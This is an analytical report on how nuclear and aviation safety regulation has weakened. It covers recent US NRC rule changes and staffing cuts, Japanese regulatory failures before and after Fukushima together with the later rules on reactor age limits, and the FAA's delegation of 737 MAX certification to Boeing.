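| November 17 | The safety advisory committee | Direct final rule | Comments close December 17 |

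The public could read and comment on all of these, though not always from the start. Camacho (2026), citing three people who knew of the draft, reported in March that the NRC was considering ending ALARA. The agency published the proposal more than three months later. Since early 2025, the White House has also required independent agencies, including the NRC, to submit major rules for review before adopting them.

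Patel (2026) reported in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* that the NRC expected to finish the licensing rule around the end of 2026 or early 2027. Lyman's group said the security proposal would "dramatically weaken" protection against terrorist attacks.

### A standard replaced by fixed numbers

The ALARA proposal is unusual because a more precise rule might protect people less. US rules limit a nuclear worker's dose to 5 rem (a unit of radiation dose) a year, and ALARA requires employers to go below that limit where that is reasonable. ALARA rests on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that the extra risk of cancer is proportional to the dose, down to zero. If so, a worker who receives 4 rem in a year runs eight times the extra risk of one who receives 0.5 rem. Both doses are within the limit, so only ALARA obliges the employer to try to reduce the higher one.

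Executive Order 14300 told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to reconsider the linear no-threshold model and the "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) standard, and to consider fixed limits instead. In *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, the agency considered a "go/no-go" system, in which a company would mainly have to show that doses stayed under the limit, and rejected it for lack of scientific support. Such a limit requires a dose below which no harm occurs. Researchers have found such thresholds for skin damage but not for cancer. A 2020 analysis that the agency cites concluded that any cancer threshold would be no higher than 1 rem, a fifth of the yearly limit for workers.

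The agency therefore kept the linear model. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) thinks this makes the proposal easier to defend in court, because an NRC review between 2015 and 2021 reached the same conclusion about the science.

The NRC proposes replacing ALARA with a "graded approach" that sets a series of fixed dose levels below the limits. Each time a worker's actual or expected dose passes one of these levels, the employer must take more precautions. The main change is that these precautions are meant to keep anyone from exceeding the limit, whereas under ALARA a company reduces doses because every reduction lowers the risk. An employer who reliably kept a worker at 4 rem would meet the new aim, even if a cheap change could have halved the dose.

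The proposed NRC rule would also make radiation dose limits more flexible. "Our radiation dose limits remain unchanged," NRC chairman Ho Nieh said in *NRC Proposes Modernization of Radiation Protection Rules, Reaffirms Current Safety Standards* (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2026). This is true of the basic yearly limits for workers and the public, but the proposal would let workers exceed some annual limits if their total over several years stayed under a cap, and let companies apply for higher public limits case by case. *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that it would also raise the dose limits for radioactive releases. The NRC would thus allow more judgment about the limits themselves, while replacing judgment with numbers for doses below them.

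The NRC's case against ALARA resembles the usual case for rules over standards. "Reasonable" has no clear stopping point. According to the American Institute of Physics, the agency says that companies and inspectors have come to treat ALARA as meaning "as low as possible". The amount companies will spend to avoid a given dose varies widely and is generally well above the NRC's own estimate of what the reduction is worth. Inspectors can enforce a vague duty unevenly. Nieh argues that fixed levels would let designers know in advance how much shielding a reactor needs.

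Some people outside the government agree in part. Kathryn Huff, who ran the DOE's nuclear office from 2022 to 2024 and criticised the secret orders, thinks ALARA is worth reconsidering because companies have often applied it too strictly. Caffrey is less convinced. She accepts that lowering radiation doses has cost the industry money but doesn't think the cost has been a great problem.

Lyman agrees with the NRC about the science but disagrees with the conclusion it drew. He says in *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation*, a Reuters report in The Daily Record, that the proposed rule change would expose workers and the public to more radiation "just to save the nuclear industry money".

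The NRC's own document partly supports his criticism. In 2021 the agency refused petitions to abolish ALARA, explaining that the standard required reasonable measures, not the lowest possible dose. It still considers that description correct, so the new evidence concerns how people apply ALARA, and the agency doubts that clearer guidance would be enough to correct this. Meanwhile it left the dose limits alone where experts had recommended stricter ones. High limits matter less while employers also have to keep doses well below them. An international commission advises that workers average no more than 2 rem a year over five years. A US expert council recommends cutting the yearly limit for the lens of the eye from 15 rem to 5, though the NRC calls the evidence preliminary.

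The NRC estimates that the change would save the industry about $9.5 million a year. Even if all of it went to the country's 95 or so nuclear plants, each would save only about $100,000. The estimate leaves out effects that the agency could not quantify, which might include cheaper shielding in future reactors. If the savings are this small, ALARA has not been much of an obstacle. If they are much larger, some would probably come from cutting protection that now lowers people's doses.

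Existing plants could keep their current programmes, and Nieh does not expect major changes at them. Any loss of protection would therefore probably appear first at new reactors. The NRC's plan is still stricter than the DOE's, since the DOE dropped ALARA in January 2026 without directly replacing it, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

Public comment can be followed by looser rules. The NRC's draft of its March rule for advanced reactors would have required plants to keep the public's doses from radioactive releases as low as reasonably achievable. After comments, the final version required only a programme to control the releases and monitor the environment, and the NRC said its general radiation rules were sufficient. In April, Campbell (2026) suggested in *Navigating Nuclear* that this change might signal the NRC's wider plans, and the July proposal showed that he was right.

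### How a DOE approval can help to win an NRC licence

A pilot reactor needs an NRC licence before its owner can use the design for commercial power. The October rule lets the owner cite an earlier DOE or military authorisation as evidence that the design can perform its safety functions. The executive order behind the rule went further, saying the NRC should review only risks arising from the new use, not those the other department had already addressed.

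The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Reviews of Reactor Designs Previously Authorized by U.S. Department of Energy* requires applicants to show how the earlier authorisation meets NRC rules and to account for any change in design, site or hazards. The agency received 136 comments on its April draft, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*. Supporters, including Valar Atomics and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group, called the ordinary route slow and expensive. Critics included the Union of Concerned Scientists and energy agencies in Oregon and New York. Some critics feared that classified military data would prevent outsiders from checking the safety case.

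After these comments, the NRC added a subsection clarifying that applicants must meet all its existing requirements. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the agency also said nothing in the rule lets it skip an independent review. This settles what the law requires, but not how closely reviewers will examine work that another department has approved.

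Through this rule, the DOE's orders can now affect commercial reactors as well as test reactors. If a DOE reviewer accepted weaker evidence because the new orders required less, NRC staff would have to notice. In January, Lyman warned in *Breaking News Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives* (2026) that the NRC had already agreed to greatly narrow its later reviews. The final rule, at least as written, is more cautious than he feared. On November 23, the NRC added voluntary guidance for such applications after receiving 56 comments on a draft, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026).

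### Fewer chances for outsiders to object

People who live near a proposed reactor can ask for a contested hearing, in which a board of judges examines their objections to the licence. The November 3 rule sorts these hearings into three tracks. The NRC expects the two slower tracks to take about 11 to 13.5 months and the fastest to take less than six. Judges must decide on hearing requests by fixed dates, which the NRC will extend only in extraordinary circumstances. Objectors must now name the legal requirement they think the application fails to meet. The new procedures apply to cases the NRC announces from December 3.

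Public comments led the NRC to drop two proposals: limits on which non-lawyers could represent objectors, and a requirement that objectors argue the substance of their case before judges decided whether to hear it (National Law Review, 2026). Either would probably have been hardest on residents with little money. But NRC staff will no longer have to compile a file of relevant documents for each hearing, which may make it harder for objectors to find what they need.

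The change to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts that Congress established in 1957, could have a larger effect on safety. The NRC published it as a direct final rule, which takes effect on February 1, 2027, unless the agency receives significant objections by December 17. The agency chose this method because it considers the change uncontroversial. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), the committee would lose:

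- its automatic review of licence renewals
- its review, every three years, of the NRC's reactor safety research
- its power to recommend a new rule and get an answer within 90 days

The rule also removes physical security and emergency planning outside plants from the committee's scope. The commissioners could still ask it for a particular study, so they would decide which of their own decisions the committee examines.

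Nieh says the change lets the committee concentrate on new and important safety questions, and the committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, has endorsed the rule. That argument has some merit, since nine people can't study everything. The loss of the committee's licence renewal reviews is harder to defend, because the Associated Press found in 2011 that the NRC's own renewal reviews involved little independent checking. The NRC expects to save about $390,000 a year, which is a small return for giving up an independent check on ageing reactors.

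### Fewer inspections and fewer experienced staff

The NRC became less open about its inspections. In March 2026, Nilsen's CNN report *Trump has undermined the agency* described an internal plan to cut annual inspection hours by 40%, which the commissioners had not yet voted on.

| Type of inspection | Proposed cut in hours |
|---|---|
| Emergency preparedness | 56% |
| Security | 48% |
| Radiation protection | 38% |
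| Reactor safety | 30% |

The inspectors stationed permanently at each plant would stay. The NRC's spokesman said that inspections had averaged more than 1,900 hours a year since 2018, presumably at each plant, while safety had steadily improved. A 40% cut would leave about 1,140 hours. Jeremy Groom, who is in charge of reactor regulation, told staff that inspectors find little in security, radiation protection and emergency planning because companies now manage these well.

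A plant with few inspection findings may be safe, or inspectors may be missing something, as they did at Davis-Besse. An NRC employee told Nilsen that inspectors had made significant safety findings that plants had missed, but did not expect the inspection cuts to cause a major accident. Stephen Burns, a former commissioner, did not object to a reduction in itself but said the agency would have to check afterwards whether it had been right. That would be easier if the NRC first cut one kind of inspection and compared the results.

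The agency is also losing staff. Many employees retired early in 2025, during the administration's drive to shrink the government, and the White House's 2027 budget proposal would cut nearly 200 more full-time posts. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told a congressional hearing in May 2026 that the agency had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks" and would replace them with interns and fellows. The remaining reviewers have tighter deadlines and must judge reactor types that nobody has operated commercially.

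### Commissioners whom the president can dismiss

In June 2025 Trump fired Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chairman, in an email that gave no reason. NPR's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) quotes a White House spokeswoman saying that organisations work better "when leaders are rowing in the same direction". No president had removed an NRC commissioner before, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*.

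A year later, the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) overruled the 1935 decision that such commissioners' protection had rested on. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the president must be able to remove officials who use presidential power, because they must answer to him. In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor listed the NRC among the agencies that would probably lose their independence (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026, *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies*).

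The judgment concerned only the Federal Trade Commission. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), it is likely, but not certain, to apply to other commissions that issue and enforce binding rules, as the NRC does. On the same day, the Court upheld removal protections for Federal Reserve governors because of the institution's distinct history.

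The ruling also strengthens the White House review of rules, because the president can now dismiss a chair who refuses to submit a rule, according to National Law Review. The threat of dismissal may be enough to make chairs comply. Jody Freeman, a Harvard law professor, told Clark and colleagues that the commission regulating electricity markets resisted Trump's efforts to favour coal in his first term, but that she strongly doubted it would do so again.

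Congress could still protect the agency's judgment, for example by requiring a supermajority for important decisions, as the Congressional Research Service suggests. The president's party usually holds a bare majority on these commissions, so at least one member of the other party would have to agree. But opponents could also use the requirement to stop the agency from acting at all, including from tightening a rule.

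### The harm that delay can do

The government's best argument for these changes is that slow review also harms people. It wants to raise US nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050, partly to power data centres for artificial intelligence. In its radiation proposal, the NRC says that, by holding back nuclear energy, the way people apply ALARA may do more harm to society than the very low doses it prevents. A new reactor that replaces a coal plant prevents deaths from air pollution, so a year of needless delay can mean more deaths. As with the safe projects discussed earlier that reduce another danger, a regulator that counts only the accidents it prevents will be too cautious.

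The NRC does not estimate how many lives faster approval would save, and its argument supports some of the changes much better than others. It supports licensing deadlines, small test reactors and not repeating tests that another department has done well. It does little to justify fewer inspections at plants that already produce electricity. It also does not explain why the DOE kept its orders from the public, since posting them online when the companies received them would hardly have delayed anything.

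Some of the changes may even delay new reactors. An agency that has lost its senior staff will find it harder to judge unfamiliar designs quickly. The American Nuclear Society (2025), a professional body that wants more reactors, said that dismissing commissioners without cause creates uncertainty that "threatens to delay America's nuclear energy expansion".

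## What weakened nuclear regulation in Japan before and after Fukushima?

After the accident at Fukushima Daiichi, the Japanese parliament, the Diet, set up its first independent commission to investigate the government. Ten outside experts, with the right to demand documents, collected testimony from 1,167 people and questioned senior officials in public. The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (2012) called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the Tokyo Electric Power Company (Tepco), which owned the plant.

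Part of the problem was that the main regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, was inside the economy ministry. Regulators also asked the companies what they wanted when planning a new rule, and the companies replied through a lobbying association, the Federation of Electric Power Companies. Tepco had reason to resist new rules because they could help people who were suing it or force it to stop reactors. The regulators also had reason to resist them, because they had told the public for years that the plants were safe and a new requirement would have suggested that they had been wrong.

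Some of the worst failures happened without any change to the rules. In 2006 regulators issued stricter earthquake guidelines and asked owners to check their plants against them. Tepco was due to finish by June 2009 but privately moved its deadline to January 2016. When the earthquake struck in March 2011, Tepco had made none of the necessary reinforcements to the three oldest reactors at Fukushima Daiichi. The regulatory agency knew about the delay and accepted it. It also kept no records of its instructions to Tepco on tsunami defences, so outsiders could not have known how little was being done.

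### The thirty-minute blackout

A reactor needs cooling for days after it shuts down because the fuel keeps producing heat. Most of the cooling pumps run on alternating current from the grid or, if the grid fails, from diesel generators. Losing both is called a station blackout. Batteries can then keep instruments and some valves working for a few hours.

Japan's 1990 design guidelines required nuclear plants to survive only a "short-term" blackout. The Japan Times' *Long term power loss not foreseen in nuclear guidelines* (2011) quotes a note to the clause saying that "no particular considerations are necessary" for a long blackout, because workers could be expected to repair the power lines or the generators. The clause gave no figure, but regulators and companies took "short-term" to mean less than 30 minutes. A spokesman for the Nuclear Safety Commission, which wrote the guidelines, said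 in 2011 that they were not binding. Kenzo Miya, a nuclear engineer, answered that no company could get permission to build a plant without following them.

By 1991 other countries were requiring plants to prepare for long blackouts, so the Nuclear Safety Commission formed a working group to reconsider Japan's guideline on them. According to The Japan Times' *Nuclear power plant collusion* (2012), the group consisted of five experts and officials from Tepco, Kansai Electric and a research institute that worked closely with the power companies.

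In October 1992, Nuclear Safety Commission staff asked power companies to "write a composition" on why plants need not prepare for blackouts of more than 30 minutes. Tepco wrote that proper management would keep the plants safe enough. Kansai Electric wrote that the risk was extremely low and did not belong in the guideline. The working group put Tepco's text into its report and left the guideline unchanged in 1993. The Japan Times reported this in *Watchdog let utilities justify omitting nuclear plant power supply safety steps* (2012). The documents became public in June 2012, ten months after the commission decided to release all such papers. An official said the staff had forgotten about them.

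The English summary of the Diet's report attributes this request to the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, which did not exist until 2001, but the full Japanese report correctly names the Nuclear Safety Commission. Although the Commission was meant to be the independent check and was not part of the economy ministry, its staff then worked in the Science and Technology Agency, which promoted nuclear research. Taking the regulator out of the economy ministry would therefore not have been enough to prevent the request.

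Officials had at least three more chances to reconsider. The Independent Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident (2012), a private inquiry, describes a July 2001 meeting about a blackout at a plant in Taiwan, where damaged switchgear had cut the supply although the grid and the generators were sound. An official from the new agency assured the Nuclear Safety Commission that reactors of the Fukushima type could last at least eight hours in a blackout, while grid failures in Japan usually lasted about 30 minutes. Nobody pursued the question. In 2006 the agency and Tepco both learned that a tsunami reaching the level of the Fukushima site would cut off all its power. In 2007 an earthquake set fire to a transformer at another Tepco plant, which showed that damage to ordinary equipment might endanger a sound reactor. Tepco then added fire engines and an earthquake-proof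 emergency building, and the building proved very useful in 2011, but regulators did not revise how they ranked equipment for earthquake protection.

On March 11, 2011, the earthquake cut the grid connection, and the tsunami flooded the generators and many of the batteries. The times below come from Tepco's analysis, as the Diet's investigators reported it.

| Reactor | What was left after the tsunami | Water began to uncover the fuel | Time since the tsunami |
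|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | No grid, generators or batteries | March 11, 18:10 | About 2.5 hours |
| Unit 3 | Batteries, until before dawn on March 13 | March 13, 9:10 | About 41.5 hours |
| Unit 2 | No power, but one cooling system happened to keep running | March 14, 17:00 | About 73 hours |

The official's eight-hour estimate assumed working batteries, so it did not apply to Unit 1. The other two reactors lasted much longer than eight hours, and their fuel still melted because power did not return for days. Changing 30 minutes to eight hours would therefore probably not have saved them, but portable pumps and power supplies, with crews trained to use them, might have. In 2002, after the September 11 attacks, the American NRC had ordered plants to prepare for the loss of all power. The Japanese agency knew about that order and did not pass it on to Tepco. The Diet's investigators thought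 the accident might have been preventable if the agency had done so and Tepco had acted.

The private inquiry was more cautious. It thought the wording of the guideline had probably discouraged people from studying blackouts caused by earthquakes and floods. But it also thought that, because scientists knew so little about tsunami risk, better planning might not have prevented a meltdown. Better planning would still have let the crews vent the reactors and pump in water sooner, so less radioactive material might have escaped.

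### Severe-accident measures left to the companies

A severe accident exceeds what the designers planned for and badly damages the fuel. Three Mile Island and Chernobyl led other countries to prepare for such accidents. Germany and France fitted filters to the vents that relieve pressure in an emergency, and the American NRC made operators check each plant for weaknesses, first to internal failures and then, from 1991, to outside events such as earthquakes.

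In May 1992 the Nuclear Safety Commission "strongly encouraged" Japanese companies to plan for severe accidents but did not require it. The economy ministry argued that existing rules already made such an accident almost inconceivable, and that responding to one called for engineers' own knowledge and flexibility. The second argument is respectable, since a detailed rule written in 1992 could easily have prescribed the wrong response. The companies finished their plans in 2002, and nearly all the plans dealt with faults inside the plant.

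The ministry had meant to check the voluntary severe-accident plans about every ten years, as part of a wider safety review that was also voluntary. After Tepco admitted in 2002 that it had falsified inspection data, the government tried to tighten supervision by making the wider review compulsory from October 2003. It left out the severe-accident plans because officials thought the methods for estimating severe-accident risk were too immature to be legally required. The private inquiry concluded that this ended the regulators' regular checks of the plans and let the plans stagnate.

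The Diet's commission objected to the measures being voluntary. It found that some severe-accident equipment was weaker than the ordinary safety equipment it was meant to back up. When regulators began to consider compulsory measures in 2010, the companies' association lobbied hard to slow them down. The private inquiry thought the voluntary approach mattered less than the regulators' failure to keep expanding the plans. This is partly right, because compulsory plans that covered only internal faults would not have helped much against a tsunami. But after 2003 the regulators had no routine occasion to notice that the plans did not cover tsunamis.

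### Capture, weakness or culture

The Diet's commission called the relationship between the regulators and the power companies a typical example of "regulatory capture". *Lessons From Fukushima* (2013), which compares the four main Japanese inquiries, shows that they did not all agree. The cabinet-appointed committee clearly blamed Tepco but was vaguer about the government. It seems to have thought the regulators' main problem was a lack of staff, technical knowledge and authority over the companies, and it did not discuss cosy relations. It even called the government's preparations "reasonable to a certain extent", given how administration works. Still, it wanted the new regulator to be independent of the bodies that promoted nuclear power.

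The private inquiry also stressed the regulators' weakness. Officials moved between posts as generalists, the companies had far more money and expertise, and it was unclear how the two safety bodies divided their work. The IAEA later criticized the division of responsibilities too, and said regulators had not challenged the general belief that a severe accident was unthinkable. Tepco's own inquiry said nobody could have anticipated such a tsunami, but the company largely abandoned that position over the following year.

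Lack of expertise explains much of the regulator's behaviour. An agency without enough engineers has to rely on the companies' knowledge and may be unable to tell a good argument from a convenient one. But this doesn't explain the request of October 1992, when officials asked the companies for reasons to support a conclusion the officials already favoured. Officials who merely lacked knowledge would have asked how long a blackout could last. Even so, the documents don't show the companies pressing a reluctant regulator to drop a rule, which is the kind of proof Carpenter and Moss ask for. The officials seem instead to have come to share the companies' view.

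A third explanation is national culture. Kiyoshi Kurokawa, who chaired the Diet's commission, wrote in the preface to the English summary that the disaster was "Made in Japan" and came from habits such as "reflexive obedience". In his more specific Japanese preface, he connects capture to nearly 50 years of rule by one party, and to a system in which officials and managers joined an organisation after university, rose by seniority and stayed for life. The Japanese version is more useful because a government can change these arrangements.

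Obedience also poorly explains why companies resisted their regulators for decades. Japanese culture does not explain why American officials raised limits to suit worn equipment or let the Davis-Besse plant keep running. It also does little to explain why crews at two neighbouring Japanese plants, both run by Tepco, acted differently. The cabinet's committee found that crews at Fukushima Daini checked that a backup water supply worked before they relied on it, while those at Unit 3 of Fukushima Daiichi did not. Its *Executive Summary of the Final Report* (2012) acknowledges that conditions were easier at Daini, which still had outside power, but considers the response at Daiichi inappropriate.

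### A forty-year limit with one extension

The June 2012 law that created the Nuclear Regulation Authority also set a fixed limit of 40 years on reactor operation, which the new authority could extend once by up to 20 years. Japanese law had previously set no limit. The ministers behind the limit said extensions would be rare.

Before the system changed in June 2025, owners had applied to extend the operation of eight reactors and the authority had approved all eight, so extensions were not rare.

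| Reactors | Start of commercial operation | Extension approved |
|---|---|---|
| Takahama 1 and 2 | 1974 and 1975 | June 2016 |
| Mihama 3 | 1976 | November 2016 |
| Tokai 2 | 1978 | November 2018 |
| Sendai 1 and 2 | 1984 and 1985 | November 2023 |
| Takahama 3 and 4 | 1985 | May 2024 |

The limit also led some owners to close reactors without applying for an extension, and the count leaves these out. To keep running a reactor past 40 years, an owner had to pay for a special inspection and expensive upgrades, which was not worth the money for small old reactors. The limit forced owners to decide by a known date, and in 2015 power companies permanently closed five reactors that were near or past 40 years old.

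Japan's 40-year limit on operating reactors is not a physical threshold. In July 2020 the Nuclear Regulation Authority said that how long the country should use its reactors was a policy question on which it should not give an opinion, and that its own job was to judge whether a particular reactor met the safety standards. This was a defensible view of its role, but it meant that when ministers later wanted to change the limit, the regulator had already said it should have no say in the matter.

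### What the 2023 law changed

Nearly all of Japan's reactors stood idle for years after 2011 while their owners upgraded them and the Nuclear Regulation Authority reviewed them. The idle time still counted toward the reactors' 40-year operating limit, and the companies wanted it excluded. In 2022, with fuel prices high after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the government took up their request.

Its solution was to move the age limit from the reactor safety law, which the Nuclear Regulation Authority enforces, to the electricity business law, which the economy ministry (METI) enforces. The ministry now decides whether a reactor may run beyond 40 years. METI's *Promulgation of Ministerial Ordinance Partially Revising the Regulations for Enforcement* (2025) describes the new system as based on energy policy. It says the existing 60-year maximum "is maintained", but owners may exclude time when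 a reactor was shut down for reasons beyond their control. The Diet passed the law in 2023, and the system took effect on June 6, 2025.

Takahama 1, on the Sea of Japan coast, is an example of what the ministry's statement leaves out. The reactor began commercial operation on November 14, 1974. Under the old law, its 40 years ended in November 2014, and it would have had to close permanently when its extension ended on November 14, 2034. It was already shut down for an inspection when the Fukushima accident happened, and it did not restart until July 28, 2023. If the ministry excluded all the time from March 11, 2011 to the restart, about 12 years and four and a half months, the reactor could run until the end of March 2047, when it would be 72 years old. If the ministry excluded only half of that period, the reactor could run until January 2041.

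The ministry is right that the limit is still 60 years, but the years are now counted differently. Anyone could check the old limit with a calendar, whereas the new one depends on officials deciding which shutdowns were the owner's fault. A shutdown under a court order that a higher court later overturned would be easy to judge. A long safety review would be harder, because the regulator's caution, the owner's poor paperwork or both may have prolonged it.

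Whether the excluded years should count depends on the part of the reactor. Neutrons make the steel vessel brittle only while the chain reaction is running, so the companies have a good argument for excluding idle years in the vessel's case. But concrete and cables keep aging in an idle plant, and designs from the early 1970s become more outdated, which inspections cannot fix.

The five commissioners of the Nuclear Regulation Authority approved their part of the plan by four votes to one on February 13, 2023. The geologist Akira Ishiwatari voted against it, objecting that the change did not rest on any new scientific or technical finding and did not make reactors safer. He added that if time spent under review does not count toward the operating limit, a longer and more careful review could mean that a reactor is older when it finally closes. One of the four who voted in favour complained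 that an outside timetable had rushed them.

Instead of a single review at 40 years, owners must now have a plan for managing ageing before a reactor passes 30 years of operation, and must get the authority's approval for a new plan at least every ten years after that. If the authority refuses, the reactor has to stop, even if the ministry has allowed it to keep running. The authority's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, presented this as stricter than the old system. It is stricter in one respect, because a reactor still running at 60 or 70 will face another full review. But the old law required reactors to close eventually, which protected the public even if the reviewers made a mistake. The new law relies far more on the reviews, which get harder as reactors grow older than any that engineers have run before.

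Hardly any of this was secret. The bill went through both houses of the Diet, newspapers reported the dissent, and the ministry consulted the public on the detailed rules and published the results. The composition of 1992, by contrast, took 20 years to come to light. But the bill amended five laws at once, including one on renewable energy, so members could not vote separately on the age of reactors. The authority's staff had also met ministry officials privately several times in 2022, before the commissioners had discussed the change. The authority acknowledged those meetings only after an anti-nuclear group made them public.

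There was no new evidence about old reactors, so the change does poorly on the first of the four earlier questions for judging whether a rule change reflects learning or erosion. It does better on openness. It is also reversible in principle, since a later Diet could restore the old limit, but by then owners will have spent money expecting longer reactor lives and will argue that they deserve to recover it.

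### How independent the new regulator has been

On November 13, 2024, the Nuclear Regulation Authority refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart. It had approved 17 reactors under the standards adopted after Fukushima, and this was its first rejection. The standards forbid owners to place important safety equipment above a fault that may move. The authority found that an active fault close to the plant might continue under the reactor building, and the owner, the Japan Atomic Power Company, could not show that it didn't.

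The decision is good evidence of the regulator's independence. The company had strong reason to fight it, since it owned only one other surviving reactor, Tokai 2, and the government wanted more reactors running. The rule also made the decision easier, because it put the burden of proof on the company and did not require the regulator to weigh the value of the electricity against the chance of an earthquake. Before 2011, regulators had usually resolved doubts about earthquake risk in the owner's favour.

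The authority's one refusal in 18 decisions was fairly easy to make, though. The authority had suspended the review because the company had rewritten descriptions of its drilling samples in the documents it submitted. The company can also apply again with new evidence. The refusal is weak evidence of how the authority would treat a well-prepared application for a reactor that the country badly needed.

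Some critics think the authority has become too independent. Suzuki's *Creating the "shape of this country"*, part of a review ten years after the accident, argues that its independence has turned into isolation. He compares its rules to homework that the authority sets and the companies complete, with everyone assuming that a pass mark means safety. He says this creates a new "safety myth", because the authority has to think of every danger in advance and the companies have little reason to do more than it asks. George Apostolakis, a former commissioner of the American NRC, told the review that the Japanese rules were "really killing the industry".

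Suzuki wants the regulator to set goals, let each company decide how to meet them, and talk to companies much more freely, as Japan's financial regulator does with banks. Companies know their own plants best, and the old severe-accident plans show that work can go unchanged for years once it is marked complete. But Japan got those plans by leaving the method to the companies. Shunichi Tanaka, the authority's first chairman, insisted on holding discussions with companies in public because people would suspect anything agreed in private. Suzuki replies that a company is unlikely to ask for a cheaper or more sensible rule in front of an audience that distrusts it. He also cites press reports that commissioners settled a policy on volcanic ash with their own staff in private before the public meeting, which suggests that even the authority has found complete openness difficult.

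## Did the same happen in aviation, offshore drilling and chemical plants?

Other dangerous industries share the conditions that weakened nuclear regulators: a few large companies, rare accidents and an agency with fewer experts than the firms it oversees. Official inquiries have examined regulators' failures in American aviation and offshore drilling, and a US programme to protect chemical plants from terrorists ended in 2023 when the law authorising it expired. An air crash kills hundreds of people at most, so these cases are better evidence about regulators than about catastrophes.

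### Aviation: checks by the manufacturer's own staff

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve a new aircraft design before an airline can fly it. The agency gradually gave up much of its power to check a manufacturer's safety case with its own engineers. US law lets the FAA delegate this work to qualified people in the industry, and the agency has done so for more than 50 years. Many of these delegates were engineers whom the FAA appointed individually, and they dealt directly with an FAA contact. A rule adopted in 2005 let the FAA authorise a whole company instead. An experienced company such as Boeing then chose the employees who would act for the FAA, and those employees dealt with the agency's engineers through company managers.

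According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the FAA meant to leave the review of familiar, low-risk designs to manufacturers and concentrate on new or safety-critical ones. But it left the review of one such design, a piece of software on the 737 MAX, to Boeing.

In 2011, facing competition from a more fuel-efficient Airbus, Boeing decided to fit larger engines to its existing 737. The engines had to sit further forward and higher, which changed how the plane handled when its nose pointed steeply up. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down. MCAS used only one of the plane's two sensors to measure its angle.

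| Date | What Boeing did | What the FAA did or knew |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to react to an unwanted activation and found the result "catastrophic" | Boeing did not tell it |
| June 2013 | Staff planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an older system | A Boeing employee acting for the FAA agreed to the plan |
| April 2015 | | It kept for itself the approval of the stabiliser safety analysis |
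| March 2016 | Managers approved a version that worked at lower speeds and could move the stabiliser 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6; hours later, Boeing asked to take MCAS out of the pilots' manual | An official who did not know about the new version agreed to the request |
| December 2016 | | It handed approval of the stabiliser analysis to Boeing |
| January 2017 | | It rejected a second analysis covering MCAS because of errors, and let Boeing approve the corrected version |
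| March 2017 | | It certified the plane |

The staff who made the 2013 plan wrote that presenting MCAS as new might bring "greater certification and training impact". Boeing says it mentioned MCAS to the FAA many times, sometimes describing it as a new system, and that FAA staff watched the stronger version in flight tests. A team of international regulators found that separate groups had received the information in fragments, and that Boeing had not updated the certification plans to describe the low-speed version. FAA records include 88 papers on particular issues with the MAX, but none specifically on MCAS.

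In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks on the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 staff for some 1,500 Boeing employees who acted on the agency's behalf. Of the 24 engineers in that office, only six were senior. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA said they had experienced "undue pressure".

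Outsiders could read the 2005 rule, which the FAA had first published as a proposal. The Transportation Department's auditors warned in 2011 that the FAA had much less say than before in who acted on its behalf, and in 2015 that its inspections of delegated work often turned up minor faults such as paperwork errors. In February 2017, a month before the MAX was certified, unions representing FAA staff told the agency that after-the-fact audits were unlikely to catch an unsafe design. But the decisions to hand over the MCAS analyses were internal, and pilots did not know the system existed.

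On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta made MCAS push the nose down more than 20 times, until the pilots lost control. On March 10, 2019, the same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The two crashes killed 346 people. After the first, the FAA reviewed its own work on MCAS and, in a draft report it never finished, found no breach of its rules. The Department of Transportation's inspector general later concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

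The House report called this regulatory capture. Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The inspector general blamed unsuitable guidance, poor communication and a structure that did not make Boeing's delegates independent enough. Those problems are enough to explain what happened with MCAS. There is better evidence of capture in two other cases, where FAA managers overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour on the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection.

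### How much delegation was to blame

Aviation authorities around the world delegate certification work to manufacturers because the manufacturers' engineers know their own products best. *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, puts the FAA's certification engineers at roughly 400 and Boeing's engineers at 40,000 or more, so the agency could not repeat the company's work. Flying also became much safer while the FAA was delegating. By the FAA's own figures, deaths per 100 million passengers in US commercial aviation fell by 95% in the two decades to 2018, and US airlines had one passenger death from 2010 to 2018.

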